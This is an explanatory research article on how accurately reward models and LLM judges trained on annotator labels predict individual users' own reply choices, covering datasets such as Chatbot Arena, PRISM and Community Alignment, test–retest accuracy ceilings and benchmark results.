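# How well reward models trained on annotator labels predict individual users' own choices

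## What is being predicted, and from whose labels?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text and can answer the same question in many ways. Developers need to evaluate far more answers than any human staff could read, so they use automatic scorers to tell better answers from worse ones. A reward model gives a reply a numerical score and is trained to score preferred replies higher than rejected ones. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to choose the better of two replies. Developers use both to compare and train assistants, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant to produce replies that a reward model scores highly.

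Reward models are usually trained on labels from annotators, mostly paid, who read someone else's conversation and record which reply they prefer. The assistant's eventual users are different people with their own purposes. To test whether a reward model trained on annotator labels can predict what users would pick for themselves, we need records in which the person who wrote the prompt also chose the reply.

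### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's method for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the usual example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number for each prompt and reply.

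A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to choices. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which gives the version in common use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

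Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten points to both replies changes nothing, so a score of 3 does not mean that a reply is good, only that it should beat a reply with a score of 2. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all labeled pairs:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

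Suppose a user asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. Reply A offers five small changes to the working week, and reply B offers five ways to move into another field. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives a 69% chance that the annotator picks A. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training adjusts the model more strongly, to narrow or reverse the gap.

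If 100 annotators label the same pair and 69 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(69/31), which is again 0.8. The gap would be the same whether all 100 wavered between the replies or 69 firmly wanted small changes and 31 firmly wanted a new career. One drawback of pooling many people's labels is that a single score can't distinguish these cases.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no such fitting. A developer gives it instructions, the prompt and both replies, and it returns a verdict. What counts as "better" depends on the judge's general training and the wording of the instructions. The order of the replies can also change the verdict, so careful users run the comparison twice, once in each order. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, where they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which reply leaned further towards a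 given set of values. When the two verdicts conflicted, they kept the one to which the model had assigned the higher probability.

Besides this position bias, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) lists biases towards long replies and towards the judge's own writing. It also points out that agreement among several judges shows only that they are consistent with each other, since they could all be wrong about the user.

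The two kinds of scorer are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because some of the "annotators" whose labels train reward models are LLM judges. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), these preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted LLM, or both.

### What pairwise accuracy counts

The same test works for both reward models and LLM judges. An evaluator takes comparisons that were not used in training and measures pairwise accuracy, the share in which the model or judge picks the reply that the person picked. A reward model picks a reply by giving it the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the test on 16,038 votes that 6,120 people had cast on the website Chatbot Arena.

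The measure ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.8 counts the same as a gap of 8 in the same direction, so a scorer gets no credit for indicating when it is unsure. Frick and colleagues left out ties, as others usually do, because a tie has no winner. The percentage therefore describes only comparisons in which the person had a preference.

Frick and colleagues also measured how closely a scorer's ranking of the 20 language models in their data matched the public's. This differs from pairwise accuracy because mistakes about single votes can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a scorer may rank the models fairly well while often mispredicting individual votes. Pairwise accuracy is the relevant measure for predicting individual users' choices.

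### The annotator and the user

OpenAI's contractors mostly judged prompts that customers had typed into a test interface. OpenAI told them to infer what the writer intended and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that, because the labelers did not write the prompts, their interpretation could differ from what the user meant.

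With the career question, for example, the user knows whether they have already tried small changes, whether they can afford to retrain, and whether they want a plan or just some encouragement. The annotator has only one line of text. More text does not necessarily close this gap. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that automatic evaluators could not reliably identify the user's choice even when given the query, the user's stored memories and both replies.

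Annotators also judge replies by their employer's standard, whereas users can prefer a reply for any reason. An annotator's instructions may put truthfulness or safety ahead of what the prompt's writer seems to want.

Some annotators judge replies in their own conversations. Crowdworkers did so for the data Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), choosing between two replies at each turn and continuing with the one they chose. But Anthropic asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply (or, when they were probing for bad behavior, the more harmful one), and it selected workers partly for the sophistication of their dialogues. They were also a narrow group. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies collect such data, reports that the labelers all lived in the United States, that 68%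 were White and that over 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Whether a choice is the user's own therefore depends on whose standard the person applies and whether they had any use for the answer, as well as on who wrote the prompt.

### Three records of people's choices

Three large public collections meet these conditions to different degrees. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where visitors compare language models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people around the world to talk to language models and rate the replies. Zhang and colleagues collected the third, Community Alignment, at Meta. The medians below for PRISM and Community Alignment come from their comparison of the datasets.

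| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | The voter | The participant | Researchers or the annotator for the opening prompt; the annotator for every later turn |
| What the person does | Votes between two replies | Rates up to four replies on a slider | Picks the best of four replies |
| Payment | None | £9 an hour | $28–90 an hour |
| People | About 90,000 by January 2024 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
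| Choices per person | Fewer than 3 on average | Median 19 | Median 67 |

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives replies from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one reply is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To produce a public ranking, it fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per reply. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

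Arena votes are very nearly users' own choices, since voters are unpaid, write their own prompts and judge by whatever standard they like. Some visitors presumably come to test the models and don't need an answer. A greater limitation is that the site has little information about who is voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that Arena's voter identifier is based on a network address, not an account. People who share a connection can therefore look like one voter. Arena is a good test of a scorer meant for everybody, but it has too few votes from each person to be a good source on what one individual likes.

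PRISM's conversations are somewhat less natural, but the dataset includes more information about each person. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first described themselves and their values in a survey. Most then held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. They wrote their own opening prompts and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two new replies at each turn. Researchers turn the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated reply as the preferred one.

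Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so the 8,011 conversations record people's own judgments of replies to their own prompts. But the conditions differed from everyday use. Participants were paid, the instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards values and controversy, and the models were told to keep replies within 50 words, so participants had little chance to show a preference for thorough answers.

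Zhang and colleagues' paper on Community Alignment also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, a figure often attached to Community Alignment itself, for instance in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026). The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a fixed set of 60 and chose among four replies to each. None of the respondents had written the prompts, so the survey measures personal taste in replies to someone else's question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might apply other criteria to their own questions.

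The dataset proper holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Their instructions were to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", whereas ordinary annotators follow a company's rubric. The result comes close to a user's own choice in conversations that the annotators opened themselves, but in those that began with a ready-made prompt, the opening choice is an annotator label given under an unusually personal instruction. At least ten people judged the same replies to 2,582 of the ready-made prompts, which makes it possible to see where people disagree about identical text. The researchers prompted a model to write several replies at once that reflected diverse values, so the replies tend to differ more than those from ordinary sampling.

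### Scorers that have already learned from users

All three collections can serve as training data as well as test data, so the meaning of an accuracy figure depends on what the reward model was trained on. If a model trained on annotator labels is tested on Arena votes, its accuracy shows how well those labels predict users' choices. If its developers first fine-tune it on Arena votes, that is, train it further on them, it has also learned from users, and its score no longer tests annotator labels alone. The same applies to PRISM. In *PRISM-X*, for example, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants on the PRISM ratings and had 530 of the original participants try them two years later, so their experiment concerns what one can do with users' own feedback.

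Eldagla and colleagues tested a ready-made reward model on English-language choices from Community Alignment, where its pairwise accuracy was 64.0%. Refitting its scoring direction to other choices from the same dataset raised accuracy by about 3 points. The gain was still 2.9 points on 60 users whose labels were left out of the fit. The refitted model had learned something about how people in this dataset choose among this kind of reply, so a test of annotator labels has to exclude the whole source from training, not just the tested individuals.

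### Why a prediction fails

In the career question, the reward model ranked reply A higher, but the user might pick B. This can happen in three different ways, and the error looks the same in each.

A user's choice may contain label noise, which is variation that does not reflect a stable preference. The user may have skimmed the replies, or found them about equally good and clicked one. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by treating choices as a noisy reflection of the replies' underlying strengths. PRISM adds some noise because rating on a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, as Kirk and colleagues concede. Researchers can measure label noise by showing the same person the same pair again later. Inconsistent choices limit the accuracy of every predictor.

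Distribution shift is a difference between the training and test data in who judges, what people ask, or the conditions under which they judge. If the reward model learned mostly from coding questions, its errors on career advice may be weak evidence that the user's tastes are odd. Datasets differ enough for this to matter. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and Kirk and colleagues suggest the topics, the people or the incentives as possible reasons. Votes can also shift over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. This drift is therefore probably less of a problem for pairwise accuracy, which uses only the decisive votes,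 than for training on absolute ratings from different years.

Finally, the user may want something that most annotators do not. PRISM contains clusters of people who asked nearly the same question, including seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the topic was held fixed. More attentive annotators or a more typical crowd would not remove the errors these differences cause. If two people consistently prefer opposite replies to the same prompt, a scorer that gives every user the same ranking must be wrong about one of them, and avoiding that error requires some information about who is asking.

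## What is the best accuracy any predictor could reach?

Label noise limits the accuracy of every predictor, and disagreement between users further limits a scorer that gives everyone the same ranking. An accuracy of 73% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on these limits.

### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence. For each question from their own ChatGPT history, participants compared two replies, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

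| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Test–retest agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to the counts. They are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 75 repeats as independent when they came from only ten people, and one erratic participant could account for several mismatches. The 15-point difference between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 22 points.

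The study's definition of agreement is also strict. It counts a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a mismatch, even though the person never switched to preferring the other reply. With only two options, some of these people would have repeated their choice.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues measured self-consistency in far more people, but within a single sitting. Each participant talked to four models, ranked the four conversations and rated each one from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first, over 1,855 trials by 497 people. The two rankings had the same favorite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.57. This means the rankings agreed on the order of about 78.5% of pairs, if a tied pair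 counts as half.

Kirk and colleagues used this baseline as a ceiling for language models that role-played the participants, but it differs from test–retest agreement in two ways. No time passed between the two answers, so the baseline leaves out changes of mood or mind. But the two questions were different, and people can rank one reply first yet rate another higher. The way of asking also mattered elsewhere in the experiment, where the model a participant rated highest received their highest bid for a hypothetical subscription in only 72.3% of cases.

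### From agreement to a ceiling

A predictor's accuracy could exceed the 73.9% test–retest agreement. That figure compares two noisy choices by the same person, whereas a predictor can consistently guess the option the person is more likely to choose, so only one side of the comparison is noisy.

Suppose a user prefers reply A to the career question, and reports this preference with probability p each time, independently. The two answers match if the user picks A twice or B twice, so the agreement rate a is:

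a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution above one half, gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The best predictor always names A, and is right with probability p. For a = 73.9%, that is about 85%.

The same agreement rate can also arise if the user is certain about a share c of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The certain choices always match and the coin tosses match half the time, so a = c + (1 − c)/2. The best predictor gets every certain choice right and half of the coin tosses, so in this case the ceiling equals the agreement rate, 73.9%.

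All other patterns fall between these two. On any one comparison, the user makes their likelier choice with probability ½ + d, where d is between 0 and ½. The agreement rate is then ½ plus twice the average of d², and the ceiling is ½ plus the average of d. Since d is at most ½, 2d² is at most d, so the ceiling is at least the agreement rate. The average of d² is at least the square of the average of d, so the ceiling is at most the value the formula gives for a constant p.

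The reward model in the memory study reached 72.8% on strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. The model might be close to its limit or have 12 points still to gain. With sampling error in the retest included, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 60% to 91%. On the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, the model was right 88.8% of the time, so some choices are much more predictable than the retest average suggests.

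### Why people contradict themselves

The highest accuracy any predictor could reach is near 85% if users lose concentration at random, which makes every comparison slightly noisy. It is near 73.9% if users contradict themselves only on pairs where they have no preference.

Both seem to happen. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found PRISM participants who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings, the two differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 conflicting pairs with identical text, the researchers classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye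 is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These proportions cover only conflicting ratings and depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. A person may also rate more generously on the slider one day than another without changing which of two replies they prefer. The examples are better evidence that people sometimes have no preference and sometimes have a weak one than of how common each is.

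Ghafouri and colleagues also object to treating inconsistency as random noise, because wording and presentation order can push answers in a particular direction. If so, a predictor given the wording and order could anticipate some of the apparent contradictions and exceed an accuracy ceiling calculated from retests alone.

The calculation also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Participants who remember their choice and repeat it will raise agreement and make the ceiling look too high, while participants whose preferences have changed will make it look too low. The ten people who returned may not resemble the other participants. The researchers also selected pairs whose replies differed substantially, and people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

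*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a limit under a weaker assumption, that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right as when the other is wrong. The annotators' average accuracy is then at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. With many annotators who agree 73.9% of the time, the limit is about 86%, slightly looser than the 85% above.

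### Careless voters

Chat services can ask users to choose between two replies, but they cannot easily check whether anyone read them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model such a voter with one extra number:

P(user picks A) = ½ + η(q − ½)

Here q is the share of all people who would prefer A, and η is the user's attention, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people prefer A, a fully attentive user picks it 80% of the time, a user with attention 0.5 picks it 65% of the time, and a user with no attention picks it 50% of the time.

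To estimate η, Cai and Li propose showing users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones split their votes evenly, so nobody has to inspect the text. But the vote share depends on both attention and strength of preference. A 60% vote for the stronger model could come from fully attentive users when 60% of people prefer it, or from users with attention 0.2 when everyone does. Cai and Li mainly analyze the case where the stronger model's true win rate is known and the same for all users, and suggest that experts could measure it by labeling a few dozen examples.

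That assumption is a serious weakness for predicting individuals. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would receive a low attention score, and the service might discard the votes it needs to learn that user's taste. The alignment experiments could not reveal this problem because one reward model supplied the considered choices of all the simulated users, so they shared the same taste and differed only in attention. In one test, training on the most attentive 80% raised the resulting assistant's win rate over the original model from 63% to 67%. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference to the win rate.

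### The ceiling for a model that does not know the user

A pooled reward model, one fitted to many people's labels with no information about who gave which, can at best match the majority's choice on each comparison. Its accuracy would therefore have a ceiling even if every user were perfectly consistent. If 60% of the people who send the career question prefer A, the model does best by picking A, and it is wrong about the other 40%.

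Suppose a test contains equal numbers of comparisons on which users split 60/40, 80/20 and 95/5. A reward model that makes the same prediction for every user can reach an accuracy of at most (60 + 80 + 95)/3, or 78.3%. A personalized reward model with complete information about every user's preferences could reach 100%.

Label noise lowers both ceilings. If users' recorded choices match their real preferences 85% of the time, and 80% of users prefer one of two replies, that reply will get 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the recorded choices.

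| Split in real preferences | Pooled ceiling, consistent users | Pooled ceiling, 85% reporting | Ceiling with full knowledge of the user, 85% reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 57% | 85% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 71% | 85% |
| 95/5 | 95% | 81.5% | 85% |
| Average | 78.3% | 69.8% | 85% |

In this example, knowing the user could add at most 15 points to accuracy on average. Most of that gain would come from the questions that divide people, and only 3.5 points would come from the 95/5 comparisons.

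Measuring the pooled ceiling requires many people to judge the same pair of responses. A private conversation normally has only one judge, so the majority would have to be made up of hypothetical other users who might have sent the same prompt. Community Alignment's shared prompts, each judged by at least ten people, make an estimate possible, but small groups make agreement look stronger than it is. For example, if ten people each toss a fair coin, the larger side contains 62% of them on average, even though the underlying split is 50%.

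Researchers can avoid this bias by using different people to set the ceiling and to test the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. Under this method, a classifier score that exceeds the ceiling by more than the margin of error is a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, rather than evidence of superhuman performance.

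Developers can also hide the pooled ceiling when they merge several annotators' labels by majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard practice. In the example with consistent users, a model that always predicts the majority choice would score 100% on the merged labels but mispredict more than a fifth of individual choices.

### Ties and weak preferences

Accuracy also depends on which judgments researchers count. After quality checks, the memory study had 821 judgments: 291 strong preferences, 382 slight ones and 148 ties. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, because participants had repeated the slight ones less reliably. Applying the retest figures to each group shows how much this choice can matter:

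| Judgments counted | Number | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All, with ties scored as 50% | 821 | 62–72% |
| All except ties | 673 | 65–77% |
| Strong preferences only | 291 | 74–85% |

An ideal predictor's accuracy would be 11 to 13 points higher in the last row than in the first, even though it would be no better at predicting a particular choice. The ranges leave out the retest's sampling error, so they are more an illustration of the effect than a measurement of it. The memory study did make a matched comparison, between its model's accuracy on strong preferences and the retest rate for strong preferences.

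Dropping ties biases the sample of votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calls excluding them a "best-case analysis" for detecting a difference between two models. On Chatbot Arena, ties were concentrated among closely matched models, so dropping them removes a disproportionate number of difficult comparisons.

A tie can also mean that both replies were fine. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets from sites like Chatbot Arena, where ties made up 30–40% of the votes. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, where two models can easily both be right. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of results by 1–3%, which suggests that ties contain little information about which model is better.

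## How often do standard reward models and LLM judges pick the reply the user picked?

Reward models and LLM judges given no information about the user pick the reply the user chose in roughly 52% to 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this variation comes from which comparisons are used and whether the model was trained on data from similar users.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

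Frick and colleagues published accuracies for 13 reward models and a range of LLM judges in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The reward models and judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the labels suit this question because every voter had written the prompt. The researchers sampled Arena votes so that 20 well-known assistants appeared about equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They chose strong assistants because they expected the replies to be harder to tell apart. Just over half of the prompts were in English.

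The table gives some of the results, including the rank correlation between each scorer's ordering of the 20 assistants and the voters' ordering.

| Scorer | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6% | 0.91 |
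| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Always pick the longer reply | Simple rule | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

With this many votes, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so the best judges were clearly ahead of most reward models. They were only about a point ahead of Athene-RM-70B, which several of the benchmark's researchers had helped develop. Combining several judges raised accuracy to only 68.6%.

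Five of the 13 reward models were less accurate than a rule of always picking the longer reply, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the largest. On votes where the person chose the shorter reply, Nemotron was right 62.7% of the time, the best result of any scorer, compared with 52.7% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for Starling-RM-34B. Selecting votes by their outcome exaggerates such differences, since any scorer that favors long replies must do badly when short ones win. But the spread suggests that reward models differ in how strongly they favor long replies, and that a model that favors them less than Arena voters do is less accurate as a result.

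A judge's accuracy also depended on its instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% with one published set of instructions and 62.8% with another, a bigger difference than between GPT-4o and Athene-RM-8B. Accuracy varied by subject as well, with GPT-4o's rising to 72.6% on math prompts, perhaps because a wrong answer gives most voters the same reason to reject a reply.

These scores do not cleanly measure how well annotator labels predict users' choices. The reward models were trained on different mixtures of human and AI-generated labels, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that some scorers may have been trained on the test votes. The pooled ceiling for these votes is also unknown, so GPT-4o's score may be close to it or far below it.

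### Good rankings from poor predictions

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all the scorers but ranked the 20 assistants almost perfectly. This is less odd than it looks.

Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons. A scorer that always picks X ranks the two models correctly and matches 60% of the votes, without identifying which prompts Y handles better.

An even weaker scorer would do. Suppose it picks X's reply on 55% of prompts, and its picks have nothing to do with which reply the voter liked on that prompt. Over 1,000 comparisons the 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so X will come out ahead almost every time. The scorer agrees with the voter when both favor X or both favor Y:

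0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51

It has the correct ranking and an accuracy of 51%.

PPE has about 1,600 comparisons per assistant, so unrelated mistakes largely cancel out in a ranking of the assistants, but mistakes that consistently favor the same assistants do not. Always picking the longer reply predicts more individual votes correctly than the Skywork model does, but it ranks assistants poorly because it favors wordy ones over terse ones.

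Ranking assistants correctly helps least in predicting individual votes when the assistants are closely matched. On the Elo rating scale that Arena used, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Someone who always picked the higher-rated model without reading the replies would rank the two models correctly but still mispredict over 40% of the votes.

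A reward model can rank assistants well overall and still badly misjudge one of them. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had five reward models score assistants' replies to 805 standard prompts and compared each assistant's average score with its Arena rating. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to assistants with higher ratings. Yet some assistants scored far higher than their ratings justified, especially Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained directly on preference comparisons. The other overvalued assistants had also gone through this kind of training.

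Zhu and colleagues measured the error as the difference between the win rate implied by the reward model's scores and the win rate implied by the Arena ratings, divided by the larger of the expected win and loss rates. For a Skywork reward model comparing the SimPO assistant with GPT-4o-mini, the error was 0.639. If the Arena ratings implied a 40% win rate for the SimPO assistant, for example, an error of this size would mean that the reward model's scores implied 78%. The corresponding error for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against GPT-4o-mini was only 0.032.

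CHARM shifts all the overvalued assistant's scores by a constant so that its win rate matches the ratings, relabels the comparisons with the adjusted scores, and trains the reward model further on the new labels. This raised the Skywork model's accuracy on the chat portion of a standard benchmark, RM-Bench, from 68.7% to 73.9%. Before the adjustment, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the replies labeled as preferred as in the rejected ones. Afterwards, they appeared only 0.61 times as often.

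A constant correction can fix how often an assistant wins without identifying which comparisons it should lose. It reverses the reward model's closest calls, whether or not users disagreed with them. Zhu and colleagues tested the recalibrated models on benchmarks and average win rates, not on individual votes, so it is unclear whether the correction helps predict a user's choice.

### Comparisons that divide the judges

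PPE includes many comparisons where one reply is plainly better. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, which is meant to focus on cases where taste matters because it tests reward models that adapt to individuals. It draws on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so its labels also come from the people who wrote the prompts.

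The researchers filtered the data in three steps. First, they kept only users with at least five preference pairs, which removed more than 12,000 of the 13,383 Arena users. Next, they used GPT-4o-mini, which matched their own judgment 83% of the time, to remove prompts and replies that reasonable people would not disagree about, such as a request to sort seven numbers. Finally, five LLM judges assessed each remaining pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped every pair on which all five agreed. For PRISM, they also dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings.

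| Pairs left (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with five or more pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Judges disagreed | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper elsewhere gives the final number of PRISM users as 723.

The last step pushes LLM judges' accuracy towards 50%. The researchers discarded 66 of every 100 Arena pairs that reached this step. If a judge agreed with the user on 50 of those 66 and on 19 of the remaining 34, its accuracy would be 69% on all 100 pairs but 56% on the benchmark. Discarding pairs that the judges unanimously got wrong raises measured accuracy, but judges that beat guessing should be unanimously right more often than unanimously wrong.

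The scores for judges with no information about the user look much like this invented example:

| Scorer | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama judges (three sizes) | 53.7–56.7% | 51.7–54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 judges (three sizes) | 60.7–62.2% | 55.1–56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Pooled reward models fine-tuned on users' votes | 68.3–71.5% | 61.7–64.3% |

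On Arena, the margin of error is about 4 points for the Llama judges and 5 for the fine-tuned reward models. On PRISM, it is only 1 to 2 points for both. A Llama judge's 54% on Arena could therefore be due to guessing, and it is not a fair estimate of how the judge would do on ordinary votes. The largest Llama model and GPT-4o-mini were also among the five judges that did the filtering, so the benchmark may be harder for them than for models that had no part in it.

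Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the Llama judges on Arena but only slightly better on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the newest Gemini models on the public Arena data. Moving from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro added 5 points on Arena and nothing on PRISM, which fits that explanation. But the pattern could also arise because newer models have more knowledge and skill, which many Arena prompts reward, while most PRISM conversations concern values or controversies and have short replies. Testing the judge on votes cast after its training would help separate the two explanations.

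The reward models in the last row did best on both datasets, largely because of their training. Ryan and colleagues trained them on the unfiltered Arena and PRISM data, leaving out only the comparisons reserved for testing. The training data included other users' choices and the test users' own earlier ones, without identifying who made them. The models' scores therefore don't show how well reward models trained on annotator labels predict users' choices.

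The benchmark also exaggerates the advantage of such training over prompting. The largest fine-tuned Llama model beat the Llama judge of the same size by almost 15 points on Arena, but the filter had removed pairs that were easy for judges, and no reward model trained on votes was used to select them. The fine-tuned model may have been able to use regularities, such as a preference for longer replies, on pairs where the judges' reasons conflicted.

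### Learning from what users type next

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Instead of collecting votes, they treated each user's next message as a reaction to the reply before it. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

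The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, to sort the reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They recovered some probable positive cases from the ambiguous middle level and discarded the rest of it, which left 186,000 replies labeled 1 to 4. They then trained a reward model to estimate the separate probabilities that a reply's label exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The model's score is one plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the reply's expected label.

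On the PPE votes, the larger version of WildReward picked the user's choice 62.5% of the time, in the middle of the 59.2% to 64.6% range for eight conventional reward models. Those eight were trained on preference pairs, while WildReward reached about the same accuracy by training on reactions that cost nothing to collect. The comparison included some models newer than those in the original PPE results. A revised Skywork model scored 63.6%, up from 56.6% for the earlier version, but Athene-RM-8B still had the highest score, 64.6%.

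Peng and colleagues also ran the same models on RewardBench, a popular benchmark whose labels do not come from users judging their own conversations. Many of its pairs consist of a correct reply and one with a known flaw.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Users' votes in PPE |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (revised) | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 60.6% |
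| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 62.5% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8% | 64.6% |

A reward model that scores above 90% on a standard benchmark can still pick the reply the user picked less than 90% of the time. The ranking of the models also changes. Of the models in this table, Athene-RM-8B scores lowest on RewardBench and highest on users' votes.

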